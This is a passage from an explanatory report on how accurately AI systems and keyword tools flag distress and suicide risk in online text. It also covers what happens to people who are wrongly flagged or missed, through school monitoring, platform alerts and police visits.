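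To test this directly, researchers could recruit people who agree to share their posts and speak to a clinician within a day or two of writing some of them. For short-lived self-states, researchers could instead send them a few questions on the same day, such as whether they had felt close to anyone or free to make their own choices. Comparing the answers with both the annotators' labels and the model's flags would show whether errors came from the model or from the text.

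### Is it enough that a person checks each flag?

Defenders of these systems can reply that a flag is only a prompt for someone to look at the post, not a diagnosis. Human review works well for many false alarms, since a moderator who sees "I'm deceased" under a comedy clip can quickly dismiss it.

Reviewing flagged posts does not catch misses, because nobody looks at the posts the system leaves unflagged. If a model underrates the severity of posts in Chinese, reviewers will not see the ones it missed, and may even conclude that Chinese speakers on the platform are doing well.

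Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the model. Dorn and colleagues found that the better models usually agreed more with annotators who did not speak the dialect than with those who did. A reviewer from outside the community might therefore confirm a false flag for anger, and the review would increase confidence in the results without making them much more accurate. Even reviewers who know the community have only the text, and the Delft annotators often disagreed until they discussed their cases.

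A service could reduce these problems by having people who know the community's language review the posts it flags, along with a random sample of unflagged posts from each language or group. If 5% of the unflagged posts in one language were seriously worrying, a sample of 200 would contain about ten. The service would also need a few hundred labelled posts from its own users before it started, since both Pall and Yadav's models and the Delft models improved with about that many. These steps would not identify people who keep their distress out of their posts.

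## How many flags would be false in ordinary use?

How many of a system's flags are correct depends on its accuracy and on how common distress is among the people it monitors. Sensitivity is the share of people in distress whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom it leaves unflagged. Together with the base rate, the share of people who are in distress, they give the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are correct:

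PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a platform has a million users and a system screens them with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 2% of users are in serious distress, the system flags 16,000 of those 20,000 people. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980,000, or 49,000 people, so only about 25% of its flags are right. If 0.1% of users are in serious distress, it makes 800 correct flags and almost 50,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% are right.

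The table gives the PPV of this system and of two with higher specificity. Sensitivity is 80% throughout.

| Base rate | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7% | 44% |

The same system can work well on a mental-health forum, where distress is common, but produce mostly false flags on a general platform. Higher sensitivity hardly helps. With a base rate of 2% and a specificity of 95%, only 29% of flags would be correct even if the system missed nobody.

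The base rate also depends on what the system looks for. Maladaptive self-states are common, even among people with no disorder, while serious distress is much rarer. Many flags for self-criticism would therefore be correct even though the writer needs no help.

### Results on more realistic text

*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* covers 171,468 entries that 22 teenagers typed on their own phones. Trained staff labelled 749 of them (0.44%) as related to suicide. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found 86% of these, but only 36% of its flags were correct. By these figures, it wrongly flagged just 0.7% of the other entries, but there were so many of them that the false flags outnumbered the correct ones.

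A list of words and phrases adapted to teenage slang also found 86% of the suicide-related entries, and 57% of its flags were correct. In a younger, lower-risk group, where 0.06% of entries were related to suicide, the list's F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40. The researchers did not test GPT-4o mini on that group, but if its error rates had stayed the same, about 7% of its flags would have been correct.

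Even a correct flag may not mean that the writer is in danger. Staff checked all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one group and judged 53% to be about suicide. Of the entries about suicide, the researchers estimated that 14.5% sincerely expressed the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour, while 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration. So about 8% of all the flagged entries sincerely expressed current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour, which is probably what a worried parent would assume a flag meant.

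Tests on artificial messages can give more favorable results. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter from Verily, the health company that employs most of them. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. They projected that 72% of its flags would be correct if 2% of messages were crises.

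However, the harmless messages were about things like appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. On a second dataset, specificity fell to 85.9%. At that specificity and a base rate of 2%, only about 12% of flags would be correct.

A model with a high PPV can also miss many crises. On the simulated messages, OpenAI's moderation model had a projected PPV of 90%, higher than that of Verily's filter. It wrongly flagged only one harmless message, but it missed 58% of the crises.

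### What a study of real use would have to measure

Nobody can calculate a PPV from the CLPsych 2025 scores. Recall in that competition measures how similar passages are, not what share of the posts or people in distress a system found. The organisers did not report specificity, which is how often systems correctly left a post unmarked. The base rate would not carry over to ordinary use either, because the organisers selected timelines from mental-health forums.

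Researchers studying real use would first have to decide whether to count false flags by post or by person. If a system has a specificity of 99% per post and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of people at least once when each writes 20 harmless posts (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Clinicians would then have to label a random sample without knowing what the system had flagged. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Simulations* for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for its developer, Slingshot AI. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model checked each conversation four times and flagged it if it judged it worrying at least three times. It flagged all six of the conversations that the clinicians had identified and five others, giving a PPV of 55% and a specificity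 of 99.2%.

These are good results, but six cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, and the interval for positive predictive value (PPV) runs from about 23% to 83%. At a base rate of 1%, clinicians would have to review about 10,000 conversations to find 100 cases.

Reviewers could do less work by checking one random sample of flagged cases and another of unflagged ones, then weighting the results by how common each group is. The unflagged sample would still have to be large because missed cases are rare. On the illustrative platform with a 2% base rate, they make up 4,000 of the 935,000 unflagged users, or about one in 234.

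The study would also need enough cases to report results for different groups, because a good overall PPV could hide lower accuracy in some of them. Psychiatric News (2021) describes research on health records suggesting that suicide-prediction models may be less accurate for Black and American Indian or Alaskan Native patients.

### When is a flag worth acting on?

Suppose a system estimates that a person is in serious distress with probability p. Let C_FP be the cost of acting when the person is fine, and C_FN the cost of doing nothing when they are in distress. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

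p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. A service with those priorities should act even on cases where it expects 20 false alarms for every person it reaches.

The threshold depends on what happens after a flag. The weights in this table are invented, with one unnecessary help message counting as 1. A miss is weighted by the benefit that a person in distress loses when the service doesn't act, so its weight is small if the action would have done little good.

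| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a message with helpline numbers | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Have a moderator read the post | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Call emergency services | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

On the illustrative platform with a 2% base rate, 25% of flags are correct. With these costs, a flag justifies sending a help message or using a moderator's time, but not calling emergency services. With a base rate of 0.1%, a flag doesn't justify even a help message.

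People will disagree about how harmful each kind of error is, partly because the harms are hard to express in a single unit. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, point out that clinicians and patients differ in how they weigh the two errors. They also suggest that a clinician might use a higher threshold for referring someone who has strong support from family and friends.

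A service can act in stages, with moderators checking flags before it takes a more serious step. Suppose moderators read the posts of all 65,000 people flagged on the illustrative platform and pass on 90% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 14,400 true and 4,900 false cases, so about 75% of the remaining flags are correct, which is enough to justify a more serious step. But at two minutes per person, reading the posts would take nearly 2,200 hours, or a week's work for about 54 full-time moderators.

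If the team has time for only 5,000 cases, it should start with those with the highest probabilities and stop when time runs out, even if many of the remaining cases are above 5%. It should use the cost formula only to decide when to stop early.

Studies of patients' health records show that flagging only the highest-risk cases can miss most suicide attempts. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, researchers flagged the 1% of mental-health visits with the highest predicted risk. Of the flagged visits, 11% were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days, but these visits accounted for only 18% of all attempts. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the top 5% accounted for 43% of attempts, and 5.4% of the patients in that group attempted suicide. The models differ, but the comparison suggests reviewing five times as many visits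 would catch a little over twice as many attempts.

When a chat model answers only yes or no, the wording of the prompt can act as a hidden threshold for flagging. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* tested prompts on 100 transcripts from a German youth helpline. At the low risk level, a prompt without examples had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.49, while a prompt with examples had a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.92. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.71 for both. At a base rate of 2%, about 4% of flags would be right with the first prompt and 11% with the second. But a service that switched from the first to the second could correctly flag only a little over half as many at-risk people.

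### Can a service trust the probability?

The cost formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for instance, that about 5% of the people the system gives a 5% probability are in serious distress. A system can rank everyone correctly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it doubles every probability.

Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into groups by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were correct:

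error = the sum over all groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, tested eight models on 14 qualities of text, such as politeness and emotion. Each model rated texts and estimated the probability that each rating was close to the human one. GPT-5-mini's ratings agreed best with people's, with a rank correlation of 0.61, but its confidence was wrong by 47 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.47).

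A small Qwen model had the lowest error, 0.18. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer, rather than from the confidence it stated. This method requires access to those probabilities, which a service has if it runs the model itself.

Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled texts for each quality often reduced the error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but it also pushed most probabilities close to the average. If the same thing happened to a distress detector with a base rate of 2%, nearly everyone would get a probability of about 2%. Those probabilities would be calibrated, but none would reach the 5% threshold, so the service would flag almost nobody. The problem probably lies in the model's confidence rather than the recalibration. If that confidence barely predicts whether the model is right, accurate recalibration has to put most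 cases near the average.

The evidence on mental-health tasks is thinner and not very reassuring. Pall and Yadav's classifiers were badly overconfident on tweets, and correcting their confidence did not improve their ranking of posts. In *Towards Cross-Task Suicide Risk Detection via Speech LLM* (2025), a model for assessing suicide risk from speech had a calibration error of about 0.10 when trained separately for each task. This error is much lower than GPT-5-mini's, but discarding the model's least confident predictions hardly improved accuracy. A version trained on several tasks together was better calibrated, and its accuracy improved more when its least confident predictions were discarded.

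*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* compares ratings of veterans' suicide risk by ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini with those of mental-health professionals. The models underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. A service that relied on such ratings would make both kinds of mistake, and moving the threshold for a flag would reduce one only by increasing the other.

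Telling a model that a case is uncertain may not make it less confident. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were overconfident on medical questions, and adding uncertainty cues to the prompt did not meaningfully lower their confidence.

Calibration can also fail because the base rate changes. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of distressed and other users, then run it where 2% are distressed. If each group writes the same way in both settings, the developers can correct the odds, p / (1 − p), like this:

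corrected odds = stated odds × 0.02 / 0.98

A stated probability of 90% then becomes about 16%. To act on true probabilities above 5%, the service would have to set its threshold at about 72% on the classifier's original scale.

Researchers often skip this correction. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 167 such models. The developers of 41 models artificially increased the share of cases in their training data, and they recalibrated only one of those models afterwards. Developers checked calibration for only 15 of the 167 models.

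### Forty years of the same problem in suicide prediction

Suicide-prediction models usually forecast an event from a patient's health records, which is harder than recognising distress in a post. But in both tasks true cases are rare, so false positives can outnumber them, and clinicians have much more experience with suicide-prediction models. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides were among patients in the low-risk group.

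Later models are more accurate overall but predict rare events about as poorly. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most had an overall classification accuracy of at least 0.80, but for most of them the positive predictive value (PPV) for death by suicide was 1% or less.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 53 studies. In studies that followed patients over time, the models identified slightly under half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. The PPV, the share of flags that were correct, was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment.

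The researchers also calculated how a model would do in different populations if it were ten times as likely to flag a true case as it was to flag anyone else, a ratio slightly better than the pooled results.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
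| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Some published models seem to do far better because their developers used similar numbers of people with and without the outcome. In one such study of children in emergency departments, 47% of the sample had harmed themselves and the PPV was 90%. At a base rate of 2%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 18%. Many datasets of social media posts are similarly balanced, so high precision scores on them may be misleading for the same reason.

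Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to use for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm should get an assessment of their needs and effective aftercare.

A low PPV may still be good enough if the help is cheap and the harm it prevents is severe. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), Ross, Zuromski and colleagues modelled two ways of helping American patients flagged by a suicide risk model. They counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health.

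| | Safety plan and follow-up calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly health-care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| PPV needed for suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for suicide deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

Several existing models meet these requirements. A required PPV of 0.8% means accepting about 125 unnecessary offers of follow-up for each one that goes to someone who would otherwise attempt suicide.

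The estimates depend on generous assumptions. Most of the evidence that the treatments work comes from people who had sought emergency help, often after an attempt, and those people may respond differently from patients who get an unexpected call. If the follow-up calls were half as effective, the PPV needed for attempts would double to 1.6%. Ross and colleagues also assumed that 99% of patients would accept the calls, which seems unlikely for anonymous users of a forum. They recommend pilot studies and consider large-scale use premature.

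Seyedsalehi and Fazel draw on this work to argue that nobody should reject a model for its PPV alone. They write that a low PPV may not matter if the help offered to flagged patients does no harm and has other benefits. But they know of no trial that has tested whether using a suicide-prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

The two sides largely agree on the figures but disagree about whether to ration help by predicted risk when a model misses half of the people who will need it. Rationing makes sense only when there isn't enough help for everyone, as with therapy or a moderator's time. A forum can show helpline numbers to all its users at almost no cost, so it doesn't need a model to decide who sees them.

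## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged or missed?

The mildest response to a flag is an automatic message with helpline numbers, which nobody else sees. For someone wrongly flagged for writing that one more budget meeting will finish them off, the message is a small annoyance. People who keep getting messages they don't need might learn to ignore them, but this has not been documented.

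A miss can matter more than a wrong flag, because the person doesn't see the helpline number when they might have rung it. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, an app maker's online summary of published tests, reports that one health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts. A service can avoid some of these misses by not relying on a model's judgement. Meta's *Suicide prevention*, the company's current account of its methods, describes a message of support for anyone who searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm.

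The other responses all involve telling somebody else, and most of the documented harm comes from that.

### Alerts to friends

In October 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free app for Twitter users. The app did not use a language model. It searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for listed keywords and phrases. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. Samaritans (2014) described this in its launch statement as a second chance to see worrying tweets from friends.

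Only subscribers to Samaritans Radar had agreed to take part. A petition, *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), put the number of monitored accounts at over 900,000 one day after the launch. It would take only about 3,000 subscribers to reach that number if each followed 300 accounts that no other subscriber followed.

The UK's data-protection regulator wrote to the charity that December, and the blog Information Rights and Wrongs published the letter in *ICO* (2015). The regulator cited media reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. Nobody seems to have verified that figure, but a keyword search of ordinary tweets could easily be that inaccurate. The regulator also noted that most of the app's testers had some connection to the project, and that many of them wanted it to succeed.

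Samaritans had argued that privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public. The regulator disagreed, partly because people take an email from a respected charity seriously. A former colleague might scroll past "so done with this week" on Twitter but read it very differently in an email from Samaritans.

Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and closed it permanently in March 2015. Twitter users with mental-health problems had objected that they would have to censor what they wrote, and that bullies could use the alerts to see when someone was vulnerable. The regulator concluded that the app had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law, but it knew of no complaint showing that anyone had suffered damage. So the harms were mostly feared, and nine days was too short to show whether the alerts helped anyone.

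### Review by a moderator

Facebook began using machine learning to find suicidal posts in 2017. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes how the system worked then. Classifiers scored the text of a post and the comments below it. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then combined those scores with details such as the time of day. Comments that asked for the writer's location suggested more danger than general offers of support did. Meta's current description mentions similar signals but doesn't specify the models.

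Early versions of the classifier flagged so many harmless posts that they were unusable for the reviewers. The team solved this by training it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless. Many of these were exaggerated complaints, for example about homework, and were more useful for training than random posts.

A false positive at this stage does little damage, because the reviewer dismisses it and the writer probably never finds out that a stranger looked at the post. If the model misses a post, friends can still report it, so a miss is more serious for someone who has no friends reading their posts.

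### Notice to a school or parent

Many American schools monitor what pupils write on school accounts and laptops. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell this service. Ten reported flagging activity with artificial intelligence, which may or may not mean a language model. The other four didn't specify their automated methods. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock. A typical alert gives school staff the pupil's name and the flagged text.

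In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle's monitoring software alerted schools to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. The software looks for violence and nudity as well as distress, so that share isn't a false-alarm rate for distress alone. School officials also credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

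Some staff see value even in false alarms. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of the district's enrolment. A counsellor there said the alerts let her get to know pupils she hadn't met before, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times*. That is a benefit if the counsellor has time for a friendly conversation.

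The same investigation uncovered a privacy breach. When reporters asked the Vancouver district about flagged content, officials accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents, which anyone with the link could open. Some pupils had written about suicide attempts. At least six had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender, Newsday reports. A correctly flagged pupil who badly needs help can lose as much privacy as one flagged by mistake for a story written for English class.

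Newsday also describes a trial of Gaggle in Durham, North Carolina, where an advocate reported that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to their family. Another pupil raised concerns about losing trust in teachers. The school board stopped using the software because it did not want to damage pupils' relationships with adults.

The evidence that monitoring saves lives is weak. GoGuardian, another company, claims that counties using its software have 26% lower youth suicide rates. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compares 65 counties that used the software with 1,236 that didn't, and the two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. But counties that buy the software may also hire more counsellors, and the comparison can't easily separate the effect of the software from the effect of the counsellors.

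The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports a more striking change in Neosho, Missouri, where pupil suicides fell from an average of two a year to none in the four years after the schools adopted monitoring. Two a year is extremely high for a city of about 13,000 people. The schools may have bought the software after an unusually bad period. If so, the number would probably have fallen anyway, though perhaps not to zero.

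### A visit from the police

One of the clearest cases of a person reached in time also comes from Neosho. Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* quotes *The New York Times* on a girl who messaged a friend that she intended to overdose. Software flagged the message, and police went to her home in the middle of the night. She had already taken at least 15 pills. If the software had missed the message, her mother might not have found out until much later.

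The same article describes a false alarm in Connecticut. Three officers arrived around midnight to question a 17-year-old about something she had typed on her school laptop. The words came from a poem she had written years earlier. The officers learned this within a few minutes, but the girl's mother called the visit one of the worst experiences of her daughter's life.

It is unclear how often each kind of visit happens. WHYY cites a survey in which 44% of teachers said police had contacted at least one pupil at their school because of flagged behaviour, which could include threats as well as distress. Lurye reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations in Polk County, Florida. Some of those pupils may have been in great danger, but the published figures don't show how many of the hospitalisations were necessary. A lawyer quoted in the article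 said many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

Facebook's record has the same gap, because the company refused to disclose how many of its calls to emergency services turned out to be real emergencies, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reports that the company worked with emergency services on over 100 welfare checks in one month. A year later it was contacting them about ten times a day, and the total had reached 3,500. Mark Zuckerberg described these as 3,500 people who needed help, Advisory Board (2019) reports, but the total only shows how often Facebook contacted emergency services.

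Some of Facebook's calls to local police were clearly reasonable. The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018) describes one it made after a woman in Ohio posted that she was walking home and intended to kill herself when she got there.

People can also cause unnecessary police visits without software. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes how Alicia Raimundo posted song lyrics on Facebook while staying in New York. An acquaintance reported the post as suicidal, and police spent two hours in her hotel room and took away her sharp objects. A model can misread lyrics in the same way, but thousands of times a day.

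Mason Marks, a doctor and legal researcher quoted by MPR News, feared that the possibility of a police visit would stop people from talking openly about suicide. That is plausible, and Twitter users had the same worry about Samaritans Radar. Samaritans argued at the launch that avoiding the subject would drive these conversations underground. It is hard to measure how many people fall silent, because they leave no posts to count.

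### When there is no alert

A person the software misses may be worse off than without it, because staff may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the person is fine. The American Civil Liberties Union has warned that school monitoring creates a false sense of security, K-12 Dive reports. There seems to be no well-documented case of this in schools, but it would be hard to spot. Researchers from the think tank RAND wrote in Time that studies hadn't examined how many pupils at risk of suicide the programs failed to flag.

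A calculation shows how much comfort staff can take from silence. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 10% chance that a quiet pupil is in danger. The school's software flags 80% of pupils in danger and 5% of the others, and it has sent no alert about this one. The chance that the pupil is in danger is now

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3%

But the software can only flag what pupils type. If half of those in danger never write about it on a school account, it flags 40% of them instead of 80%, and the chance becomes

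0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.6%

A teacher who would talk to any pupil with at least a 5% chance of being in danger should therefore still talk to this one, but would not if they trusted the software's advertised accuracy.

False alarms can lead to more missed cases over time. Student Privacy Compass warns that pupils may stop using school devices for fear that monitoring software will flag them. If they write about their troubles elsewhere, the software will miss more pupils in distress, although its measured accuracy on the remaining text may not change.

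### Does human review repair the errors?

Human review removes some false alarms, as it did at Facebook. Developers can also improve the software by training it on the posts that reviewers reject. But review doesn't help people who were never flagged.

Moderators also dismiss some real cases. On the illustrative platform in the previous section, these mistakes cut the share of distressed users who could get help from 80% to 72%.

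O'Daffer and colleagues found that only six of the 14 school-monitoring companies reported having a human review team. Two had their own staff respond to crises, and those staff could contact the police at their discretion. Where a company has no reviewers, school staff have to sort the alerts themselves. In Lawrence, that meant about four incidents a day, including weekends and holidays, two to three of which were non-issues.

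A whole district may be able to manage four alerts a day, but somebody also has to help the pupils who need it. Future of Privacy Forum (2021) notes that most American schools lack the psychologists, counsellors and social workers they need. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, told reporters that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention without enough counsellors.

Review also takes time, which is a problem if someone has already taken pills. Gaggle kept its links to flagged documents in Vancouver open without a login so that emergency contacts could respond quickly from their phones at night. After the breach, it began requiring a login, but only after 72 hours. Quick access could save a pupil's life, but it also leaves pupils' private writing exposed for those three days.

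Over-trust is harder to assess, because researchers don't seem to have measured it among people who review self-harm alerts. Experiments in other fields, such as aviation and radiology, have found that people often accept a computer's wrong suggestions. Reviewers also have a strong reason to act on alerts they doubt. Someone may die if they dismiss a real emergency, and they may be blamed for it, whereas the consequences of sending police to a girl who wrote a poem fall mainly on her family.

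Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an alert too quickly because they have just dismissed twenty about homework. A service could test for both mistakes by occasionally adding invented cases with known answers to the queue and checking how reviewers handle them.

### Alerts from AI chat services

By 2026, the main AI companies had begun to alert other people when a user seems to be in danger. The table draws on Meta's current description of its practices, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and two news reports, *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) and *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026).

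| Service | What leads to an alert | Who gets it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram posts | Signs of suicide or self-harm in posts, comments or live videos | Meta's reviewers, then emergency services in serious cases | In use in many countries |
| Instagram, supervised teenagers | Repeated searches about suicide or self-harm | Parents | In use |
| ChatGPT, linked teenage accounts | Signs of acute distress | Parents or guardians | In use |
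| ChatGPT, adults who sign up | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | An adult the user has chosen | Began in May 2026 |
| Meta AI, teenagers | Talk of suicide or self-harm | Parents | Announced by July 2026 |
| Google's Gemini, children and teenagers | Talk of self-harm | Parents | Apparently in development in November 2026 |

OpenAI's feature for adults avoids several of the mistakes made with Samaritans Radar. The user chooses the contact, who has to accept the invitation. If an automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that the contact may be notified and suggests ways to start a conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. The notification gives only the general reason and includes none of the chat.

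A false alarm here means a worried phone call from a friend, which the user could at least prepare for. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what the person is going through. Its announcement gives no figures for false alarms or misses, and it describes the detector only as "automated monitoring systems", so outsiders can't tell whether a language model makes the first decision. A contact who hears nothing for months may assume all is well.

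Alerts to parents are a harder case, because the person who gets the alert may be part of the problem. A teenager who writes about being afraid of a violent father could be in more danger if the father is notified. These features are too new to have much of a record, but the cases of outing in schools make this a reasonable fear.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that she hid from her therapist, parents and best friend. Nobody was alerted, and she later died. An alert to any of them might have saved her. But someone who hides such thoughts may not sign up for a feature that reveals them, and if alerts were compulsory, she might not have told the chatbot either.

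### Consent and the law

A system's legality depends partly on whether a guess about someone's mood counts as health data. In the Radar case, the UK regulator thought it highly likely that some of the flagged tweets contained information about mental health, which the law treated as sensitive. It also reminded Samaritans that people had certain rights to prevent fully automated decisions about them. Facebook left the European Union out of its detection programme, citing EU restrictions on collecting health details.

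The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits using health data without explicit consent or another listed ground. Protecting someone's life is one such ground, but only if the person is unable to consent. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. A company can argue that its decisions aren't fully automated because staff review every flag, but that argument is weak if the staff approve nearly all of them.

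American law is more permissive. The main health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers health-care providers and insurers, so it seldom applies to a platform's guess about a user. O'Daffer and colleagues explain that the federal law on education records allows schools to give their contractors identifiable information about pupils. Moen describes two new state laws that require a crisis protocol for chatbots. Companies may therefore face pressure to look for distress in some jurisdictions and limits on doing so in others.

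Courts are still deciding how far schools can go in monitoring students. In 2025, current and former students in Lawrence, Kansas, sued their district, alleging that its use of Gaggle was unconstitutional surveillance. The case was still going in September 2026, by which time a judge had ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for violating the state's open-records law (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). Parents and students can't judge how well a system works if they have to sue to see its records.

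### A platform or a therapist?

These problems have not yet arisen for the systems built for the CLPsych tasks, but their developers have suggested who should use them. Chan and colleagues, who won the 2025 evidence task, propose that social media administrators use their system to monitor high-risk users who consent. It would flag anyone whose well-being was getting worse and whose maladaptive self-state was becoming more dominant, and its summaries would help staff give tailored advice instead of just a helpline number.

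Consent removes the main objection to Samaritans Radar, but the ratings may not be accurate enough. The best well-being ratings from Chan's team were typically off by about 1.3 points. If the errors on two posts are independent, the difference between their ratings is typically off by √2 × 1.3, or about 1.8 points, which is about twice the average change in the experts' ratings from one post to the next. Many apparent declines between two posts would be errors, so a platform would have to wait for a longer trend.

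Tailored advice can also go wrong in ways that a helpline number can't. Suppose a system misses the talk with the sister in the invented post about the new job. The platform might then advise the writer to open up to someone in their family, which they already did on Sunday. The writer, who had just found the courage to do that, could reasonably feel that nobody was listening.

Tseriotou and colleagues, who organised the task, want clinical experts to review the extracted evidence, or to use the systems as an aid that presents information to them efficiently. A therapist's dashboard would fit this description, and mistakes are less dangerous there because the therapist knows the patient and can ask about a post. If the dashboard highlights "I haven't opened a bill since May" and the patient explains that their partner handles the bills, the false positive has taken up a minute of the session.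 It could still do some harm if the patient starts to feel watched and writes less freely.

A miss on a dashboard is more worrying, because a therapist who sees two weeks without a flag may skip a question they would otherwise have asked. Therapists could guard against this by asking their usual questions before they look at the dashboard. Showing how many posts the patient wrote would also help, since two weeks without posts would otherwise look the same as two weeks of cheerful ones.
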